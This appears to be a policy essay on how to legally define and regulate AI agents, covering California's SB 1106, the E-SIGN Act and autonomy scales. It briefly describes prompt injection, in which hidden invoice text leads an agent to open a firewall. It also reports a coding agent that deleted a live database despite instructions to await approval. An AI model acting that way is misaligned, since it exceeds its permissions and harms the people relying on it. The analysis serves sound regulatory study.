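# Regulating AI agents: rules based on what they do compared with rules based on what they are

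## What triggers a rule, and what an AI agent is

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal with little human involvement. An agent whose goal is to settle a company's bills, for example, can open the invoices, compare them with the orders and instruct the bank. Lawmakers who want to limit its risks can write two broad kinds of rule. A definition-based rule defines "AI agent" and attaches duties to whatever fits the definition. An action-based rule attaches duties to an action, such as paying money, changing the controls of a water plant or messaging thousands of people, whoever or whatever performs it. Because developers keep rebuilding agents, a definition that fits today's version may not cover next year's, even if next year's version makes the same payments and sends the same messages.

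### The four parts of a rule

A legal rule that imposes a duty has four parts. The trigger is the fact that brings the duty into force. The person obliged is whoever has the duty. The duty is what that person must do or refrain from doing, and the sanction is the consequence of failing to comply. With a speed limit, the trigger is driving on a certain stretch of road, the person obliged is the driver, the duty is to stay under the limit, and the sanction is a fine.

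Two invented rules show how much depends on the trigger:

- Any company that uses an AI agent to pay its bills must telephone each new supplier before the first payment, or pay a fine of €10,000.
- Any company that pays more than €5,000 to a new supplier must telephone the supplier before the payment, or pay a fine of €10,000.

Both rules require the same telephone call, set the same fine and oblige "any company", but their triggers determine which companies have a duty. A company whose clerk pays a new supplier €9,000 by hand has a duty only under the second rule. A company whose agent buys €40 of printer paper from a new shop has one only under the first.

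The trigger also determines what an inspector has to find out. To apply the first rule, the inspector must learn how the company's software works inside, while the second requires only a bank statement and a list of past suppliers. A company can avoid the first rule by altering its software until it no longer fits the definition of an agent. It can avoid the second by splitting a €9,000 payment into two of €4,500, so that each falls below the threshold at which the duty begins.

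Suppose both rules aim to prevent payments on false invoices. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that lack the risk it targets, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that have it. The first rule is over-inclusive when it requires a telephone call about the printer paper, and under-inclusive when it does not cover the clerk who pays a fraudster €9,000. The second rule has both faults too. It covers a €6,000 payment to a new firm whose owner the company has known for years, and it misses a fraud of €4,900. Few rules avoid both errors, and lawmakers usually accept a tolerable amount of each.

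Durability is a rule's ability to keep covering the same risk when a system's architecture changes. The architecture is the way the system fits together, including its models, its control program, its tools and the points where people intervene.

### How an agent works

The model inside most current agents is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot pay an invoice by itself, so an ordinary program around the model does that. Engineers call this program the "scaffolding" or, more recently, the "harness". *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as usually simple software that writes prompts for the model and converts its output into a form other systems accept. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) adds that the harness keeps track of the work so far and lets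 the agent resume it later.

Paying an invoice might go like this:

1. A person sets the goal. The control program puts it into a prompt, together with a list of available tools: read email, look up an order, make a bank transfer.
2. The model returns text that names one tool and the details, such as "look up order 4417".
3. The control program compares this proposal with its permissions. Depending on the settings, it runs the tool, refuses, or stops and asks a person.
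4. The control program adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model.
5. The model proposes the next step. The loop continues until the model reports that the task is finished, the program reaches a limit on steps, or someone stops it.

Only the third step affects anything outside the exchange between the program and the model. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a small program, called an MCP server, offer a service such as a calendar or a payment account to any agent that connects. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, 20 of which support MCP.

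The first open-source projects to put a large language model in such a loop, including AutoGPT and BabyAGI, drew wide attention in 2023 but mostly got stuck. At a workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a book at a library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Businesses have since moved beyond such experiments. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), based on the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent.

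Most of this work is still software development, but agents increasingly have the means to act elsewhere. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute and found that 67 percent were for software and IT work. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something in the outside world, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads. The number of public MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads show what developers install, which may differ from what their agents do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examined use directly by analysing millions of interactions. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls through Anthropic's public programming interface, according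 to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

### Agency without a new model

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on more than its model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* attributes an agent's behaviour to four layers working together: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment the agent runs in. It acknowledges that core capabilities come from the model, and that a single new generation of models can noticeably change what agents can do. But someone can change the other layers without changing the model.

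Permissions are the simplest case. Stein points out that ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a tool that reaches it. Human checks are just as easy to change. A settings file determines whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it acts or works through many steps from one instruction, and it has a mode that skips permission requests. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) cite the "auto-run" setting in the code editor Cursor as a case of an agent approving its own actions.

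Changes to the control program can have larger effects. Staufer and colleagues found that the same chat product may answer a question in a single turn in its ordinary mode but work largely alone in its "deep research" mode. Breeze, an agent builder from the software company HubSpot, requires a person's approval for actions by default, but a business can also set an agent to start whenever a record changes and run in the background without approval. The control program, or harness, also changes as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and developers can remove parts of it when those assumptions go out of date.

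The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* concludes that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can choose how much a system does without its user, even if the system's capabilities and surroundings stay the same. In practice, others often make this choice too. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, sets defaults that the deployer, which uses the system, or one of the deployer's employees may change. If a legal duty depends on whether the system is an agent, an employee can bring the duty into force or end it by changing those defaults, and the provider may never find out.

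There is also no agreed point at which a system becomes an agent. Toner and colleagues chose not to draw a line and listed four properties that systems can have to varying degrees: complex goals, complex surroundings, independent planning and direct action. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, and on their account even a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has some claim to being an agent. Staufer and colleagues did not settle the definition either, but they needed a cut-off to decide which products to include in their index. One of their conditions was that a system could reliably make at least three tool calls by itself. That is sensible for an index, because nobody is fined if a product is misclassified. The description at the start of this section is also imprecise, since "little human involvement" is a matter of degree.

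### One system in four builds

A water utility uses a single system for its office and network tasks. In one day the system pays a €9,000 invoice from a new supplier, changes a setting on the utility's firewall (the filter that controls traffic into its computer network) and sends 50,000 text messages to customers. The utility is the system's principal, meaning the organisation it acts for. Developers could produce exactly these results in at least four ways.

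- Build A is the loop described above. The model receives the three goals, plans the steps and calls the payment, firewall and messaging tools until the work is done.
- Build B is a fixed program that calls a model for one step in each task. Programmers wrote the sequence in advance. For the invoice, the model reads the document and returns the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, and the program pays. For the firewall, the model labels a blocked connection "safe" or "unsafe" and the program changes the setting accordingly. For the messages, the model drafts the wording and the program sends it to everyone on the list.
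- Build C is a chain of narrow programs from different firms. One extracts data from invoices, another matches invoices to orders and a third releases payments, with similar chains for the firewall and the messages. Each program passes its output to the next, and none of them plans the whole.
- Build D is build A with a person clicking to approve each action. One click releases the payment, another the firewall change, and a third all 50,000 messages.

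Products similar to these designs are on the market. Many of the business products in Staufer and colleagues' index are workflow builders, in which a customer lays out the steps and places a model inside some of them, much as in build B. They also found that control over an agent is often split between firms. The platform and the business customer each contribute to a HubSpot agent, for example, and neither can fully see what the other contributed. This problem is greater in build C. As for build D, some coding agents ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, while several browser agents ask only before risky steps such as logging in or paying.

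A durable rule treats builds with the same effects and the same risk alike, and any difference in treatment must have a reason. The builds here have the same effects by design: the same €9,000 leaves the account, the firewall ends up with the same setting, and the same messages reach the same phones. Their risks may differ, and the good reasons for treating them differently come from those differences.

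A supplier could hide instructions to the model in the text of an invoice, a trick known as prompt injection. In build A, those instructions could lead the model to call a different tool, such as one that opens the firewall. In build B, the model that reads invoices can return only a name, an amount and an account number, so the worst it can do is send money to the wrong place. Stricter requirements for build A would be reasonable in a rule against hijacking but not in a rule against false invoices, because a convincing forgery costs the utility €9,000 in either build.

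Build D is harder to judge because having an approval button does not show that it is safer. If the person reads each request and knows what a normal one looks like, their review removes some of the risk and could justify a lighter duty, but if they approve requests without reading them, build D carries much the same risk as build A. Feng and colleagues warn that users whose only task is to watch an agent may become complacent or distracted, and that an agent's approval requests may subtly steer them towards saying yes.

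A definition-based rule can pass the test if being an agent makes a system riskier and the definition identifies the builds in which it does. If only effects counted, the test would favour action-based rules from the start, because it holds the actions constant and varies only the software. A rule can also pass the test and still be a bad rule. A duty to telephone the supplier before every payment would treat all four builds alike and never go out of date, but the utility would have to call even before paying €40 for printer paper.

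## How statutes and standards bodies define an AI agent

Almost no law defines an AI agent. Osmond and Jego surveyed the field in *Mind the Gap* (2026) and found no widely adopted, binding definition of "agentic AI" in any major treaty, statute or regulation. Existing laws mostly cover agents under broader terms, such as the EU's "AI system".

Standards bodies, data protection authorities and one California senator have proposed their own definitions. These matter even when they aren't binding, because legislatures copy definitions. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) found that drafters reused the same language for laws with quite different aims. California took most of its legal definition of "artificial intelligence" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly wealthy countries, and added a phrase from the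 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That definition appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes eighteen months after it took effect, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 1106* (2026).

### What each element lets in and leaves out

Existing definitions of an AI agent draw on autonomy, goals, planning, tool use, adaptation and the absence of human review. A definition that requires all six is narrower than one that requires any one of them.

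A definition that relies on autonomy alone excludes very few systems. The OECD describes AI agents as acting "with a degree of autonomy", which a payroll program that runs overnight also has. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, does not define agents separately. Osmond and Jego note that it places all AI systems on a range from "fully autonomous to fully manual".

The requirement that an agent have goals is just as easy to meet. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, describes an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. A thermostat fits that description. Drafters therefore tend to specify "complex" or "abstract" goals, but they don't say how to measure either quality. For example, "Pay each invoice when it falls due" is a short instruction that may take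 forty steps to carry out, so it could be called simple or complex.

Requiring an agent to plan narrows a definition much more. New Zealand's guidance for businesses describes agentic AI as performing tasks by "designing its workflow and using available tools". That excludes build B, because its programmers designed the workflow in advance. The bank statement looks the same whether a programmer or the model chose the order of the steps, so an inspector has to read the code to find out which did.

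Defining an agent by its use of tools separates software that acts from software that only writes text. This definition excludes a chatbot that drafts a bank transfer for a clerk to type in, but includes a search assistant that looks up opening hours. If the concern is financial loss, the definition leaves out the riskier of the two.

A requirement that agents adapt can cover nearly every system or almost none, depending on its wording. The OECD says an agent adapts "to changing inputs and contexts", which any program that reads invoices must also do. The government of New South Wales describes an agent that "adapts continuously through learning". Most agents on the market run on a model whose parameters stay fixed after release, so a strict reading of "learning" would exclude them.

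The absence of human review is the easiest of the six to check from outside, because it concerns only whether a person looked at a particular payment before it went out. The answer depends on what counts as looking, and if a reflexive click is enough, build D falls outside the definition.

Some authorities also define AI agents partly by the technique they use. The Spanish data protection authority AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes agentic AI as large language models or other foundation models "scaffolded" with tools, databases and memory. Both phrases work in guidance, where readers can use them to identify the products the authority has in mind. If the Spanish definition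 determined which systems a law covered, it would be both too broad and too narrow, because it would include a translation program but exclude an agent that learned to balance a power grid by trial and error and contains no language model.

### One agent or several

Authorities also disagree about whether a single agent counts as agentic AI. The OECD released a working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, on 13 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. The working paper collects the features that existing definitions mention most often and distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI. AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that break down tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over long periods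 with minimal supervision. In its summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD describes the terms as related but "not interchangeable".

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, draws a similar line in *TechSonar*, its series of non-binding reports that try to anticipate technology trends. According to Osmond and Jego, the EDPS describes agentic AI as an autonomous system that pursues broad goals without step-by-step instruction, reasons and plans, uses external tools and has persistent memory. It reserves the term for an orchestrator, a program that coordinates several sub-agents.

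The OECD's distinction between AI agents and agentic AI would be a poor trigger for a legal duty. Build A, a single model in a loop with access to a bank account, a firewall and 50,000 phones, is an AI agent under the OECD's definitions but not agentic AI. If its developer divided the planning among three models that send each other messages, it would move towards agentic AI even if it made exactly the same payments. Osmond and Jego make much the same objection, arguing that the damage a system can do depends on its execution loop and its permissions, not on the number of models. The OECD's paper is meant to tidy up terminology, and a distinction by complexity is reasonable for that purpose.

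### California's SB 1106

Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1106 would have put a definition of agentic AI into California law. It began in February 2026 as a bill to shorten deadlines for data brokers, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis *SB 1106* (2026). The Senate passed that version by 39 votes to 0 on 19 May, according to FastDemocracy's page *Data brokers* (2026). On 11 June, Cabaldon replaced the bill's contents with a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence". Later documents still list the unanimous Senate vote, but it is not evidence that senators supported the definition.

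The new bill imposed no duty on private companies. It added the definition to a law on the disclosure of training data, without changing what that law requires, and required the state's Office of Emergency Services to cover agentic AI in its recommendations on threats to critical infrastructure. The definition mattered mainly because later statutes might attach rules to it. Cabaldon argued that without such distinctions the legislature could over-regulate or under-regulate tools with widely varying capabilities. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy organisation, wrote that the bill would be the first federal or state law to define agentic AI.

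Under the June text, agentic AI was "stochastic artificial intelligence" that could do all of the following, alone or together with other agentic AI:

- work towards multistep or abstract objectives by dynamically breaking them into tasks or delegating them, which "may include" changing its behaviour according to outcomes rather than the user's instructions or consent;
- control or execute actions, run code externally, use external tools, make purchases or enter accounts that require a login;
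- leave the network or shell of the system or its user. Sending data out of a network is called "egress", and a shell is the program that passes typed commands to a computer's operating system.

The text excluded systems that could respond only to direct prompts and had no network egress or shell access.

CAIDP supported the bill on condition that the definition changed. It objected to the word "stochastic", which means involving chance. Language models are usually stochastic because the software picks each next word partly at random from a weighted list. But CAIDP pointed out that developers are combining these models with other kinds of system, and that an agent without randomness could pose an equal or greater risk. Enforcement agencies would also have to prove how stochastic a system was. The randomness in a language model is often a setting, so a developer could make this even harder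 by turning it down to zero. An agent that pays invoices would still do so much as before.

CAIDP was also concerned about the requirement that a system have all three capabilities. Software that carried out tasks and used outside services would not be covered unless it also left its network independently. CAIDP expected the specific references to network egress, purchases and logins to miss some systems or to go out of date. Requiring egress can also exclude dangerous agents. An agent confined to the closed network that runs a water utility's pumps never sends anything out, so on a natural reading it falls outside the June text, though it could do far more harm than one that books flights.

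CAIDP's own wording joined the conditions with "or", which solves the problem of cumulative tests. But its opening words limited the term to AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents". Read literally, that excludes an agent working alone, which the June text had covered.

The committee's staff called the June definition "neither simple nor broad" and argued that it should be both. In their view, companies must be able to tell whether a law covers them without resolving highly technical questions about system design. A narrow definition may also exclude a system that raises the same concerns merely because its architecture differs, so the staff said a durable definition describes "what a system does, rather than how it does it". They added that a legislature can more easily narrow a broad term for a particular statute, for example by defining a "covered AI system", than widen a narrow term that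 other laws already use.

That principle is close to the case for action-based rules, but a definition of agentic AI cannot follow it fully. When a system pays an invoice, the payment is what it does, and breaking the goal into tasks is part of how it does it. The staff's own sketch, which drew on the OECD paper, has the same difficulty. It describes a system "composed of one or more agents" that can decompose tasks, adapt to changing conditions and select, direct or execute actions, "autonomously or semi-autonomously". This wording covers a single agent but does not define "agents".

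The committee instead adopted new wording from Cabaldon. The July text dropped "stochastic" and no longer required network egress. To count as agentic, an AI system had to be able to "independently" split up or delegate a goal that is abstract or takes several steps. It also had to change its own behaviour in response to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and be capable of acting in the world. The text now treated tools, purchases and logins only as examples of that last capability.

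The July amendment narrowed the definition in one respect while broadening it elsewhere. The June text listed altering behaviour without the user's consent as an optional feature, introduced by "may include", but the July text made it part of the test. This gave companies a new argument for staying outside the definition, which is that their systems wait for consent. The July text also breaks off mid-phrase. Its last example of acting in the world is "operating outside its own", with no noun to follow. GovBuddy's copy, *SB 1106* (2026), shows the same gap in both places where the definition appears. The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 0 on 1 July. At the committee's suggestion, the bill also added agentic AI to a yearly inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use.

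SB 1106 failed although nobody had registered opposition. On 5 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee placed it on the suspense file, a holding list for bills above a certain cost. The committee's 13 August results, *Suspense File Hearing* (2026), list the outcome as "Hold in committee" and give no reason. Suspense file hearings are officially about cost, but the California State Association of Counties (CSAC) notes in its *Legislative Update* that many people also see them as a way to thin out the list of bills. The fiscal committees of the two houses considered 854 bills and held about a quarter, which CSAC called "effectively dead" because they had no further chance to leave committee. SB 1106 lapsed when the session ended on 31 August (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, 2026).

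Another of Cabaldon's bills, *SB 1159* (2026), became law on 30 September without defining an agent. According to GovBuddy's text of the act, "autonomous agents", AI systems and robots do not count as a "person" under California's laws on public records, open meetings and similar matters. The public records provision defines "artificial intelligence" and "assistive technology" but not "autonomous agents". The act can work without that definition because a principal may still use an agent to request records or submit comments, provided the "volume and frequency" are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a person. An official can begin to apply that test by counting requests, without knowing how the sender's software works.

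### Osmond and Jego's four errors

Osmond and Jego compared eleven frameworks with technical documentation from six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. The sample is uneven. It includes an academic working paper and a Bank of Singapore press release, and several of the official documents, including the EU AI Act and the NIST framework, do not define agents separately. Still, Osmond and Jego find four errors that recur across the sample.

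The most common problem with definitions of AI agents is anthropomorphism. A European Commission report describes agentic systems as making "judgment calls", and the New South Wales guidance describes them as perceiving, reasoning and deciding. Osmond and Jego respond that a language model predicts the next piece of text and that ordinary code turns the text into action. They fear that regulators will try to govern the model's supposed judgement instead of examining the permissions a developer gave it. The distinction is useful, though a rule that says an agent "decides" can still regulate its permissions.

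Osmond and Jego call the next error architectural conflation, the belief that a system is agentic only if it contains several agents. The "levels of autonomy" fallacy is treating autonomy as a matter of degree. Finally, the "learning and memory" myth is mistaking stored text for learning. An agent that appears to remember last week's work usually has a fixed model and a program that retrieves old notes and adds them to the prompt. A law that required new certification whenever an agent "learned" might therefore burden a system that, in their view, had not changed.

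This last conclusion goes too far. Suppose the utility's agent saves a note that invoices from a certain supplier need no checking. The next morning the model is the same, but the system pays invoices it would have flagged the day before. That is a change for the purposes of a rule about payments, wherever the developer stores the note.

Osmond and Jego themselves define an agentic AI system as an autonomous system that pursues defined goals by perceiving context and by planning and executing multi-step actions through tools, external systems and other agents. It does so with "minimal human intervention", adapts to human feedback and operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails".

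Their definition does poorly against their own criticisms. It uses "perceiving" and "planning", words they object to in the New South Wales guidance, and "minimal", which is a matter of degree. It omits the execution loop, which they regard as the core of agency, and it would arguably exclude an agent that received no human feedback.

The reference to guardrails is the worst of these problems, because it excludes an agent that breaks its instructions. The committee analysis of SB 1106 cites a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes. The agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. A lawyer for the company could argue that, under a literal reading of Osmond and Jego's definition, it stopped being an agentic system when it broke those instructions. The wording "designed to operate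 within" would cover that agent, but the definition would still exclude agents for which a company set no guardrails.

One argument that autonomy has no degrees is that a chatbot and an agent differ in kind. A chatbot runs the model once and returns text, while an agent runs it in a loop that carries out actions. Reducing supervision does not turn a chatbot into an agent, because someone has to build the loop. This part of the argument is right, and an engineer could check whether a system has such a loop.

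But a loop is different from autonomy, which Osmond and Jego themselves describe as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action. A developer can require confirmation for every action, only for payments above €5,000, or for no actions at all. The loop is the same in all three cases, but the amount the agent does alone differs. A loop also does not guarantee agency. Build B could, without planning anything, call its model repeatedly until an invoice number had the right format.

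Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose grading agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Such scales have no natural cut-off. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) describes how researchers came to use "agent" and "agentic" interchangeably for systems across a spectrum, and predicts that this looseness will cause problems for policy. Osmond and Jego would avoid it by making the loop the test of whether a system is an agent. A legal trigger needs a cut-off, but this one would depend on a feature of today's architecture, which developers can change.

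### The "electronic agent" of 2000

The US E-SIGN Act, a federal law on electronic signatures and contracts, has defined an "electronic agent" since 2000. The term covers computer programs and other automatic tools that people use to start an action, or to answer an electronic record, "in whole or in part" without a person reviewing or acting at that moment. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers this wording broad enough to cover modern AI agents, which Congress could not have foreseen when it passed the law.

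The definition covers language models as well as simple ordering scripts, partly because its drafters named no technique and did not require goals, planning or learning. It depends on how someone uses the program on a given occasion and whether a person reviewed that action. The phrase "in whole or in part" means courts do not have to decide how much automation is enough.

The definition's legal consequence matters at least as much as its wording. Under the act, nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Software that automatically confirms orders for an online shop fits the definition, but including it does almost no harm because the rule protects the transaction and imposes no new burden on the software's owner.

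The same definition would be much less attractive in a different rule. A requirement to register every "electronic agent" would cover overnight payroll programs and standing orders for rent. Lawmakers would then add exceptions and qualifications, such as "complex" goals or "adaptive" behaviour, and these would become outdated. The act also leaves the hard question, whether the program's action binds a particular person, to the general law of attribution, which courts can develop case by case without any change to the definition.

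The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can copy into their own legislation. The Model Law defines an "automated system" as a computer system that can carry out actions without requiring review or intervention by a natural person. This definition covers both simple programs and AI, and it too serves mainly to support the validity of contracts.

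Cavello and colleagues report that after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, drafters revised definitions of AI that listed its capabilities, and the OECD updated its own definition. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a federal proposal, used the term "automated decision systems" without specifying a technique, and it needed no update. But Congress never enacted it, so companies had no reason to search its wording for gaps. E-SIGN, which has been in force for a quarter of a century, is better evidence that a definition can last.

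### When companies decide whether a definition covers them

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software rather than AI agents, leaves companies to decide whether their software meets the definition that triggers the law's duties. An employer that screens candidates with an automated employment decision tool must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

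A tool falls under the law only if its score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces a discretionary decision. Under the city's narrow definition of that phrase, the output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or override conclusions that people or other factors support. An employer that tells recruiters to weigh the score equally with the interview can conclude that it has no duty, and only the employer knows whether they follow that instruction.

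For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might use one but consider it outside the definition, or might be ignoring its duty. An outsider cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The figures therefore do not show that the other employers broke the law.

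A later audit suggests that the city's enforcement department missed many cases of non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Some of this is due to weak enforcement, which can make any rule ineffective. But the definition made enforcement harder, because the duty depends on a fact internal to the company. Both SB 1106 texts have the same weakness. A provider may know whether its system "independently" breaks a goal into tasks, but the deployer may not, and a customer who receives a text message cannot find out.

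### SB 1106 and the four builds

Suppose California had enacted either version of SB 1106 and attached a duty, such as a safety review before use, to the term it defines. Both versions would cover build A but not builds B and C, and they would differ on build D. The E-SIGN Act's definition, taken by itself, is a useful comparison.

| Definition | Build A: model in a loop | Build B: fixed program | Build C: chain of narrow programs | Build D: loop with approval clicks |
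|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1106, June text | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 1106, July text | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful |
| E-SIGN Act | Covered | Covered | Covered | Doubtful |

Build A plans its own steps, uses tools, and sends instructions beyond the utility's network to a bank and a phone carrier. It meets every condition of the June text, provided its model is "stochastic". If the developer removed the randomness, the utility could argue that the June text did not cover Build A. That argument would fail under the July text.

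In build B, the programmers broke the work into tasks before the system ran, and the model never chooses the next step. Neither text covers build B, although it pays the same €9,000 and sends the same 50,000 messages.

The June text does not cover build C, although it allows a system to qualify "in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence". That wording is circular, because the programs in the chain can help each other qualify only if the others are already agentic AI, and none of them is. The July text omits the phrase. Even if a regulator treated the whole chain as one system, nothing in it breaks down goals independently, because the firms that designed it divided up the work.

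A rule against prompt injection can defensibly leave out build B, because its invoice-reading model can return only three pieces of data. It may also be defensible to leave out build C if each program passes on equally limited data. Leaving out either build is not defensible in a rule against false invoices, because all the builds will pay a convincing forgery.

Build D comes under the June text because that text concerns what a system can do, and an approval button does not remove the ability to plan or use tools. Under the July text, the utility could argue that its system waits for "consent" before every action. A regulator could reply that the model still revises its plan between clicks without anyone's approval. Neither reading is obviously wrong. If the utility won, it would not matter whether its employee had checked the supplier's account number or had approved the payment, the firewall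 change and all 50,000 messages in four seconds.

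## Rules based on levels or measures of autonomy

Under a yes-or-no definition, a small difference between two systems can decide whether the law covers them, as the word "consent" might have done under SB 1106. The best answer is to measure agency by degree and increase the duties as it rises. An agent that tidies a calendar might then have no duties attached, an agent with access to a bank account might need a test before release, and a legislature could ban any system above a certain level.

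A level of autonomy can trigger a legal duty only if the law also provides a repeatable test, a cut-off, and a rule for systems whose permissions change after the test. No autonomy scale for AI agents has all three yet. Regulators of self-driving cars have had to work them out, and California took almost ten years to close a gap in its rules that Uber found in 2016.

### Measuring agency inside the model

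The most ambitious proposal comes from Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*. They want regulators to measure agency separately from intelligence, which the usual benchmarks mix together: a system that completes more tasks may be cleverer, more independent, or both. They divide agency into three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding from one task to the next.
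- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of returning to a person for clarification.
- Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

If an invoice arrives without an order number, a system with high independence picks the most likely order and pays, while one with low independence asks a clerk. If the bank then rejects the transfer, a persistent system looks for another way to pay.

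Boddy and Joseph would measure these traits inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the weights chosen so that the total rises when a certain property is present. Earlier work by Chen and colleagues used probes to read, and to change, a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status. The new proposal adapts that method:

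1. Researchers run the model through multi-step scenarios for each dimension and train two probes. A reader probe gives a score, and a control probe gives a direction in which to push the activations.
2. They choose the layers at which a push has the largest effect on tasks they kept out of the training.
3. Someone sets a target between −1 and 1 for each dimension. Boddy and Joseph call this control an "agency slider".
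4. As the model runs, software changes the activations *h* at each chosen layer to *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α the size of the push. It adjusts α until the reader probe's score reaches the target.

With such a score, a regulator could require adversarial tests before release to check whether an agent stays controllable and within its limit. Limits could differ by sector. An agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, to make it reliable. Insurers could charge more for high scores, and legislatures could ban the development or deployment of systems that score above a set ceiling. Boddy and Joseph also expect probes to be harder to fool than behavioural tests, because a deceptive model may adjust its outputs strategically.

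Boddy and Joseph's approach is still a proposal. They hypothesise that the probes will work and say that the approach needs validation across domains and architectures. Even if it works, the unit of measurement is a problem for a legal cut-off. They calibrate the slider so that a push of size 1 moves the reader's score by one standard deviation on a set of calibration tasks. Because this unit depends on how much the scores vary, two models could have the same setting and behave quite differently. Boddy and Joseph compare their ceilings to emission standards, but exhaust is measured in grams, a unit that is the same for every car.

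The other difficulty is that a probe measures the model, while much of an agent's independence comes from the program around it. A developer could take a model that always asks for clarification and have the control program answer every question with "use your best judgement". The model's score would stay low, but the agent would no longer consult anyone at the utility.

### Grading by the user's role

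A scale can grade autonomy by the user's role, without considering the model's internals. Feng, McDonald and Zhang set out such a scale in their work on autonomy as a design decision, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. At Level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning. At Level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences. At Level 4 the user is an approver, who steps in only to sign off consequential actions or clear an obstacle. At Level 5 the user is an observer, whose only control is an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, has adopted these levels and calls for stricter controls as they rise.

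Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and a written case that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. That body would then run its own tests. They sketch a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a required success rate, it is at Level 5. If it fails, the testers add the help a Level 4 user would give, then Level 3 help, and so on until it succeeds.

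The scale is meant to separate autonomy from ability, but this procedure partly combines them by giving incompetent agents low levels. This flaw would matter a great deal in law. An agent that processes invoices incorrectly unless a person helps at every step would test at Level 1 or 2, even if its owner runs it unattended. Raising the required success rate would also tend to lower an agent's level.

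*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, uses levels of autonomy to assign liability for harm. It grades agents on how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and how much of the outside world they can reach. Most of the liability would fall on users at Levels 1 to 3, where users are "in charge", and developers would carry more at Levels 4 and 5. In the brief's summary, however, responsibility starts to shift at Level 3. This vagueness would be a problem for a company that needs to know whether to buy insurance, but a court applying ordinary negligence law could tolerate it, since the level would be only one piece of evidence about who could have prevented the harm.

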